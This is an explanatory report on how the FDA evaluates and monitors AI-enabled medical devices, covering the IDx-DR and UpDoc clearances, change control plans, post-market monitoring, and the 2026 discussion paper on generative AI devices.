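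Following the principle involves gathering the evidence about users that the decision-support exemption does not require. But IMDRF describes the principles as a call to action, and they set no minimum performance for the team. A manufacturer could follow the seventh principle with a study of 24 readers or with a short usability test. Unless a special control requires a particular kind of study, as it does for fracture software, the manufacturer and the FDA's reviewers have to decide what study each product needs.

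The test in the draft is whether the user with the new device does at least as well as the user alone or with another device. This would stop a product that makes doctors perform worse, but it would not show a hospital choosing between software and a second doctor how the two compare.

### How much evidence the FDA has received

Published reviews suggest that many authorised devices have little clinical evidence behind them. *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use* (Windecker et al., 2025) examined the public records of 903 devices. It found a clinical performance study for 505 of them (56%) and, for another 218, a statement that no such study had been done. Only 2.4% of the devices with a study had a randomised one.

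The share of products tested with clinicians is probably lower than 56%, because a clinical performance study can consist only of running the software on stored patient data. Public summaries may also omit tests that the FDA saw, so the reviews are a better guide to what a hospital can learn before buying a product than to what the agency knew.

An earlier review, *How medical AI devices are evaluated* (Wu et al., 2021), found that 126 of 130 devices had undergone only retrospective studies, which use cases collected in the past. These studies can include clinicians, as Gleamer's did, but can't show whether a doctor who saw the software's advice would have treated a patient differently.

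Some devices don't need a trial. A program that measures the volume of an organ may need only a check against accepted measurements, and requiring a reader study would add cost but produce little useful information. The lack of a reader study is more serious for a product that claims to help people make better decisions, because testing the software alone doesn't test that claim.

### Updates, incident reports and monitoring

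Clearance applies to a product as it was when the FDA reviewed it, but manufacturers often want to retrain AI models. Significant changes normally need a new submission. A predetermined change control plan lets a manufacturer describe certain changes in advance, along with how it will test them and what effect they may have. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without another submission.

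FDA first proposed predetermined change control plans in 2019, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices*, and Congress gave them a statutory basis in December 2022. FDA has issued final guidance on these plans for AI devices, and the current version is *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025). BoneView's 2023 clearance did not include such a plan.

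Such plans can bring improvements to patients sooner, but an update that improves the model may make oversight harder. Suppose a new version of the sepsis alert finds 18 of 20 cases instead of 16, but its monthly alerts rise from 114 to 200. A plan that limited only missed cases would allow the update, even though staff would have little more than half as much time for each alert. The manufacturer should also limit the number of alerts and specify which changes require a new test with clinicians.

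Manufacturers must report deaths, serious injuries and certain malfunctions connected with their devices to the FDA. Hospitals must report deaths to both the FDA and the manufacturer, and serious injuries to the manufacturer. Reporting works best when a device visibly fails. If sepsis software fails to alert staff and a patient dies, the record may show only a late diagnosis, and staff may never suspect the software. *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (Babic et al., 2025) examined reports on about 950 AI devices and concluded that the reporting system was inadequate for judging the devices' safety and effectiveness.

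Monitoring the results directly could reveal problems that individual reports miss. The FDA's draft suggests that manufacturers watch for changes in patients, input data and users' behaviour. It notes that users may be slow to notice a decline in performance when the software is highly automated or predicts something that another clinician will deal with later. For the sepsis alert, the manufacturer could check whether nurses have started to dismiss alerts faster.

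The FDA can make a monitoring plan a condition of premarket approval or a special control for a new type of device, but it generally doesn't require one under 510(k), the route most AI devices take. In January 2026, then-commissioner Marty Makary previewed a more deregulatory framework for AI and stressed monitoring after products reach the market, according to Mondaq's *FDA "Cuts Red Tape" On Clinical Decision Support Software And Wearable Products* (2026). If the FDA reduces the evidence it requires before sale, voluntary monitoring would be a weak replacement for it.

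### Where the FDA's authority stops

The FDA regulates the product but does not direct how a hospital staffs its use. It does not set caseloads, decide who covers the night shift or protect a nurse who disagrees with an alert. Federal law bars the agency from interfering with a practitioner's decision to use a lawfully marketed device for a patient, even outside its intended use. The agency can, however, restrict a device to people with particular training or to certain facilities if safe use requires it.

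Manufacturers can't fill this gap either. Gleamer can state who should use BoneView and report how 24 readers performed with it, but a hospital that assigns less experienced readers or doubles their workload may get quite different results. To find out, the hospital would have to run its own comparison, for example by having its readers examine a sample of old X-rays with and without BoneView at their normal pace.

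## FDA and medical software that acts with little or no supervision

A clinician who uses BoneView still looks at the X-ray and decides whether a bone is broken. With some other products, no clinician checks each output, so the FDA would learn little from studying how well users catch errors. It has instead relied on trials of the software alone, or on tight limits on what the software may do.

### An eye test without an eye specialist

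In April 2018 the FDA authorised IDx-DR through the De Novo route. The software detects diabetic retinopathy, in which diabetes damages the light-sensitive tissue at the back of the eye and can cause blindness. Staff at a primary care clinic take two photographs of each eye and send them to a server, and no specialist reads them. According to the American Academy of Ophthalmology (2018), the software recommends either referral to an eye care professional or rescreening in 12 months. It makes neither recommendation if the photographs are too poor.

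Innolitics' *IDx-DR* reproduces the FDA's summary of the main trial, in which ten primary care sites enrolled 900 adults with diabetes and no earlier diagnosis of retinopathy. For part of the trial, the company sought out people with poorly controlled blood sugar to include more serious disease. The camera operators had never photographed eyes and received four hours of training. After each test, a professional photographer took more detailed images with a different camera, and three expert readers graded them without knowing the software's result.

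That allowed a full comparison for 819 people:

| Experts' finding | Software: refer | Software: rescreen later |
|---|---|---|
| More than mild retinopathy (198 people) | 173 | 25 |
| Mild or no retinopathy (621 people) | 65 | 556 |

The software found 87.4% of the cases and cleared 89.5% of the people without the disease, above the trial's targets of 85% and 82.5%. The 95% confidence interval for the first figure runs from 81.9% to 92.9%, so the true figure could be below the target. Another 35 people had no usable expert grading, and if all of them had the disease, the software would have found only 80.7% of cases. It caught everyone whose retinopathy had reached a more advanced grade, but missed three of the 19 people whose scans showed swelling at the centre of the retina, which can threaten sight.

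Retinopathy would also be less common in an ordinary clinic than it was in the trial. If 100 of 1,000 patients had more than mild retinopathy, the software would find about 87 of them, miss 13 and wrongly refer 94 others. Fewer than half of its referrals would be correct, compared with 73% in the trial.

### Limits in place of a reviewer

The FDA let IDx-DR work without a clinician interpreting the images, but only under narrow conditions. It is for adults with diabetes who have not been diagnosed with retinopathy, works with one camera model, and screens only for that disease. The labelling warns that it does not screen for glaucoma, which is more common in people with diabetes. The manufacturer must provide a training programme and show that it prepares operators to take usable photographs.

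Clinics are also instructed to refer patients with a positive result at once, and to retest or refer anyone for whom the software gives no result. In the trial, the software rejected the photographs of 38 people whose photographs the experts could grade, and ten of those people had the disease. A clinic that treated "no result" as a negative result would miss such patients.

A specialist examines the patients the software refers, so a false alarm usually leads to nothing worse than an unnecessary appointment. As with the sepsis alert, nobody has to examine the patients the software clears. The FDA accepted this partly because retinopathy advances slowly, so the next screening offers another chance to find it. Repeating the test the next day would help much less. In a separate study, 23 of 24 people got the same result all ten times they took the test, so the software will probably keep missing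 a patient it has missed once until the disease has progressed.

The FDA also noted that patients should keep seeing an eye care professional, who might catch some of the missed cases. But this safeguard is weakest for people who don't get regular eye examinations, and reaching them is one of the product's main benefits.

### UpDoc: the doctor sets the plan and the software gives the doses

On 23 December 2025 the FDA cleared UpDoc, an app that gives insulin instructions to adults with type 2 diabetes, through the 510(k) route (K253281). Too much insulin can cause dangerously low blood sugar within hours, whereas a missed case of retinopathy usually leaves time for another test.

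According to the clearance letter and summary from FDA (2025), a healthcare provider enters a treatment plan that sets the type of insulin, the starting and maximum doses, the blood sugar targets and the rules for adjusting the dose. The patient then reports blood sugar readings, meals, insulin taken and symptoms by typing, chatting or speaking to the "UpDoc Agent". A separate part of the software calculates the next dose from the provider's rules, and the patient receives it without anyone approving it first.

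The law firm McGuireWoods reports that in June 2026 the company announced the clearance as the first for medical software with patient-facing large language models. The term "language model" does not appear in the FDA's public record. MedTech Dive, however, wrote in September that no medical device on the market used generative AI in a regulated way. The two accounts may differ because the conversation is only a way to enter data and pass on instructions. The FDA's *510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary* requires later changes to keep the dosing logic "deterministic", meaning the same inputs always lead to the same dose.

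The provider therefore supervises mostly by making decisions in advance, like the limits on automatic braking that Baum and Laux describe. No single adjustment may change the dose by more than 20% unless the provider chooses otherwise. If the patient reports a symptom that the plan doesn't cover, the software locks and advises the patient to seek medical attention. Repeated dose decreases trigger a review by the provider.

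These limits do not catch data-entry errors. Suppose a patient says "one fifteen", a normal reading, and the app records 150, which is above the target range. The dosing logic could then raise the dose by correctly applying the provider's rules to the wrong number. The 20% limit would hold a 20-unit dose to 24 units, but four such increases in a row would bring it to about 41 units, unless the provider had set a lower maximum. If the plan allowed an increase every three days, this could happen in less than two weeks. The FDA's summary mentions a review for repeated decreases but not for repeated increases.

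The company tested the software and its security and ran usability studies with patients and providers, but it did no clinical testing. The FDA accepted this because an older insulin calculator, the d-Nav System, already had clearance for the same purpose and differed mainly in having no voice or chat. That is reasonable for the dose calculation, but the conversation is new, and the public summaries don't include how often the software records a wrong number. The clearance also includes a change control plan that lets the company add languages such as Spanish and Mandarin without a new submission. Each language has its own easily confused numbers, so the company should measure how often the software gets them wrong before releasing a new language.

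### The two axes of the August 2026 discussion paper

A chatbot that answers any medical question has no fixed set of rules like the ones UpDoc uses for dosing. On 18 August 2026 the FDA published a discussion paper on medical devices that use generative AI. The paper is neither guidance nor policy. *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, the web page for the paper, states that the paper does not address whether the agency already has the legal authority for the ideas in it.

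Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) describes its contents in detail. Innolitics is a consultancy that helps companies get such products cleared. The paper proposes to judge the risk of each software function on two axes. One is how independently the function acts, in four stages:

- non-directive information, such as a score for the risk of heart disease
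- information that directs someone's action
- action under a clinician's supervision
- fully autonomous action.

The other axis is how much harm relying on a wrong output could cause, from limited to severe. Three of the FDA's examples show why the agency needs both axes.

| Example | How independently it acts | Harm if it is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Advises a patient with chest pain whether to go to an emergency department | Directs the patient's action | Severe |
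| Prescribes antibiotics for a confirmed strep infection | Autonomous | Less than in the stroke example |
| Starts orders for a clot-dissolving drug for a stroke | Autonomous | Severe |

The second and third products are equally independent, but a wrong antibiotic usually does less harm than a clot-dissolving drug given to a patient with bleeding in the brain. The chest pain adviser only gives information, but a patient who wrongly stays at home may die.

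A developer can't lower a product's rating by wording its outputs carefully. Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026) explains that an output may become more directive as it becomes more specific or personal, even if it avoids words such as "should". Adding "talk to your doctor" doesn't lower the rating either. The FDA would also consider the whole conversation, because a patient might begin by asking what a drug does and end by asking whether to stop taking it.

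It would also count missed emergencies and unnecessary referrals. If 50 of 1,000 people who describe chest pain need emergency care, an app that sends all 1,000 to the emergency department misses no emergencies but sends 950 people there unnecessarily.

The grid is less clear about supervision. UpDoc's doctors approve the rules but not the doses, and it is hard to say whether the software is acting under supervision or closer to autonomously. The FDA's examples put advice on adjusting long-acting insulin near the top of the harm axis, though the agency cleared UpDoc without a clinical study. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) points out that the FDA's paper doesn't match regions of the grid to amounts of evidence or to existing device classes. The FDA's paper also doesn't settle which generative products are devices.

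### Examining software as if it were a doctor

A developer can't test every question that patients might ask a chatbot. Medical schools and licensing boards can't test doctors on everything either, so they test a sample of knowledge and skills and then supervise the doctors in practice. The FDA is considering a similar "competency-based" approach, with benchmark tests followed by what it calls clinical confirmation.

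The paper lists ten things to test, and a developer would choose among them according to the product's use and risk. The ten include recognising an emergency, refusing requests outside the product's purpose, admitting uncertainty, calculating doses, and giving consistent answers when a patient rephrases a question. The test of communication also covers automation bias. Developers would have to test the finished product as patients or clinicians will use it, because the same language model can behave quite differently when its instructions and data sources change.

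The FDA expects whoever marks a device's answers to be independent of both the company selling the device and the developer of the underlying model, and would apply the same rule to a language model that did the marking. Innolitics favours automated marking because clinicians' time is expensive. But the marking model might make the same mistakes as the device's model, so clinicians would also need to check a sample of the marks.

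Public test questions create another problem because the answers may be in a model's training data. A high score would then be weak evidence of how the model would perform with new patients. Even with new questions, the comparison with doctors has limits. An examiner can assume that a candidate who handles a difficult case can also read a thermometer, but software may handle the case and still misread the thermometer. A chatbot may also repeat a dangerous mistake with millions of patients, whereas a doctor treats only a few thousand.

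Clinical confirmation is meant to reveal problems that benchmarks miss. The FDA describes five methods, in rising order of rigour and of patients' exposure to the product:

1. The developer runs the product on records of real patients.
2. In a "shadow deployment", the product runs alongside ordinary care, but nobody treating the patients sees its output.
3. Trained actors play patients and talk to it.
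4. Clinicians judge its output in real cases.
5. Researchers follow patients in a prospective study, sometimes a randomised trial.

A shadow deployment of a chest pain adviser could show how often its advice differed from a doctor's without putting anyone at risk, but not whether patients would understand or follow the advice. Actors playing patients would help test understanding, but they have no reason to play down a symptom for fear of the hospital bill, as a real patient might.

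The FDA does not think every product needs a prospective study. Where a question has no single right answer, the agency suggests comparing the product with the consensus of a panel of clinicians or with a "median clinician in practice". The median standard is much easier to meet, since about half of clinicians do better. It might suit a rural clinic whose patients would otherwise see no clinician, but a hospital with good specialists would have little reason to accept it.

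### Sampled review and checkpoints

The paper suggests monitoring the software after release by repeating the benchmark tests, watching for declining performance, and having independent clinicians review a sample of real conversations. The human check would then come some time after an output takes effect instead of before.

Suppose a chatbot has 100,000 conversations a month and gives dangerous advice in one of every 1,000. Clinicians who read 500 conversations chosen at random have only a 39% chance of seeing even one of the 100 dangerous ones. For a 95% chance, they would have to read about 3,000, which takes 250 hours at five minutes each. If they recognise only 60% of dangerous advice, the same rate at which the loan officer in the earlier example catches errors, they would have to read about 5,000. Reading everything would take over 8,000 hours a month, so sampling is the only practical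 choice, but clinicians reading a small sample could easily find no dangerous advice.

The company could improve its chances of catching bad advice by reading more of the conversations that mention chest pain, children or overdoses, and a random selection of the rest. It could also compare the advice with what happened to patients later, because a reviewer may find a reassuring answer sensible until hospital records show that the patient had a heart attack that night.

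Sampling can't undo harm, so the FDA is also considering checkpoints for "agentic" products, which plan and carry out several steps by themselves. One of the ten tests covers whether such a product stops for a person before doing something irreversible. Software that handles a suspected stroke might gather the test results and prepare the order for the clot-dissolving drug, then wait for a doctor to release it, which would make the doctor a gate in Baum and Laux's sense.

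This is a sensible use of limited attention, since a person can correct a wrongly booked appointment later. However, the doctor at the checkpoint has only minutes to review a case the software has already assembled, so the approval may become a formality. A checkpoint also can't help a patient whose stroke the software misses, because there is no order to approve.

Some generative products in development still require a doctor to check every output. Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input On How To Regulate Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* describes two, from Cognita and Aidoc, that draft chest X-ray reports for a physician to review. In 2026 the FDA gave both a "breakthrough" designation, which speeds up the agency's review but does not allow a company to sell the product.

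### Who should answer for the errors

The FDA received more than 500 comments on the paper, according to RAPS's *GenAI*. Vaidya (2026) reports in *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* that groups representing healthcare providers want technology companies to be responsible for the products' safety and performance, because the companies that make them are best equipped to evaluate them.

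This answer is right for software that acts alone, although the providers have an obvious interest in it. Under Sterz and colleagues' conditions, a doctor who never sees an output has neither the knowledge nor the power to prevent the harm. The answer is less convincing where clinicians make some of the decisions. A doctor who enters the wrong maximum dose into UpDoc is responsible for that mistake, and a hospital that leaves the app's requests for review unread is responsible for the delay.

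A product may also have two developers, since many run on a language model that another company owns and can change without asking. The FDA would hold the device manufacturer responsible for evaluating the finished product, and asks how manufacturers should detect changes to the model. In its paper, the agency suggests a voluntary file in which the model's developer could confidentially give it details of training data, known failures and planned updates. But a developer whose model also sells well outside medicine has little reason to take part. A manufacturer could protect itself better with a contract that fixes the model version and requires notice of changes.

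Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) notes that the FDA also asked how to divide monitoring among manufacturers, clinicians, hospitals and professional societies. Each has part of the evidence. The manufacturer sees conversations from every customer, while the hospital knows what happened to its own patients. If the FDA made the manufacturer responsible for monitoring without giving it access to those outcomes, it would miss many of the most serious errors.

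Business groups were more concerned about the grid. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce supports using the two axes to decide how much evidence a product needs, but not to create a new system of device classes. It wants objective criteria and worked examples, since two manufacturers could otherwise place similar products differently. It also warns that sharp lines would lead companies to design around them. It would replace general "competency" tests with tests of the specific tasks a product performs. That is a good suggestion for a narrow product like UpDoc, but nobody can list all the tasks for a chatbot that takes any question, which is why the FDA looked to medical licensing.

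The Chamber also argues that products for patients should not automatically count as riskier, and that the risk rating should reflect whether a qualified person reviews the output before it affects care. This would reward companies for adding a reviewer. Reviewers in the experiments often followed wrong advice, so the FDA should lower a rating only if the company shows that its reviewers catch errors.

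The disagreement predates the paper. Al-Faruque (2025) reports in *Stakeholders disagree over FDA's regulatory approach to generative AI* that, after an FDA advisory meeting on generative AI in November 2024, the device lobby group AdvaMed said the agency's existing powers were sufficient, while the American College of Radiology wanted the FDA to update its routes to market.

### Less evidence before release, more monitoring afterwards

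The FDA also asked whether it should accept more uncertainty about a product's benefits and risks before release if the manufacturer monitors it more closely afterwards. Innolitics, which had proposed this to the agency in 2024, argues that a study before release tests one version of the product in one group of patients, while monitoring continues as the product and its patients change. It adds that such a study can bankrupt a small company before it sells anything.

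The first part of that argument is sound. According to Medical Device Network's *FDA seeks industry feedback on AI medical device safety monitoring*, the FDA has said that tests on stored data are not designed to predict how a product will behave in changing, real-world conditions. Small tests also miss rare errors. If a chatbot gives no dangerous advice in 300 test cases, its true rate could still be as high as 1%.

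But monitoring finds errors only after they reach patients. If 1% of answers contained dangerous advice, a release to 100,000 people who each asked one question would produce 1,000 dangerous answers, while a first release to 1,000 people would produce ten. The trade would therefore be far safer if it allowed only a gradual release, with a sample size and a stopping rule fixed beforehand, than if it relied on a general promise to monitor. It would also be better suited to a screening test for a slow disease, where there is time to find a fault and recall patients. Software that starts stroke treatment doesn't leave that time, so it should have strong evidence before anyone relies on it.

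The trade also depends on the FDA acting when the results are bad. Companies have a strong incentive to run the cheaper tests before release, but much less incentive to look hard for faults in a product that is already earning money. Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, observes that FDA guidance already lets data collected after release fill some gaps in the evidence, but that the agency has been reluctant to accept this in practice. Lenz also says the monitoring ideas may need new legal authority. Mondaq's *FDA's Generative AI Discussion Paper Signals A Break From The Past* says the whole approach would almost certainly require Congress to change the law. The FDA can already require monitoring for some devices, for example as a condition of premarket approval. If it accepted less evidence for a generative product without making the monitoring and the stopping rule binding, it would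 be relying on the manufacturer's promise.

Rick Abramson, who directs the FDA centre that wrote the paper, has said the goal is to issue formal guidance on generative AI in general and on narrower topics. Covington warns that this could take months or years, as it did after the agency's first discussion paper on AI devices in 2019. The FDA authorised its first change control plans in 2020, years before it had guidance or a specific statute for them, so its decisions on individual products may again establish its practice before it issues guidance.
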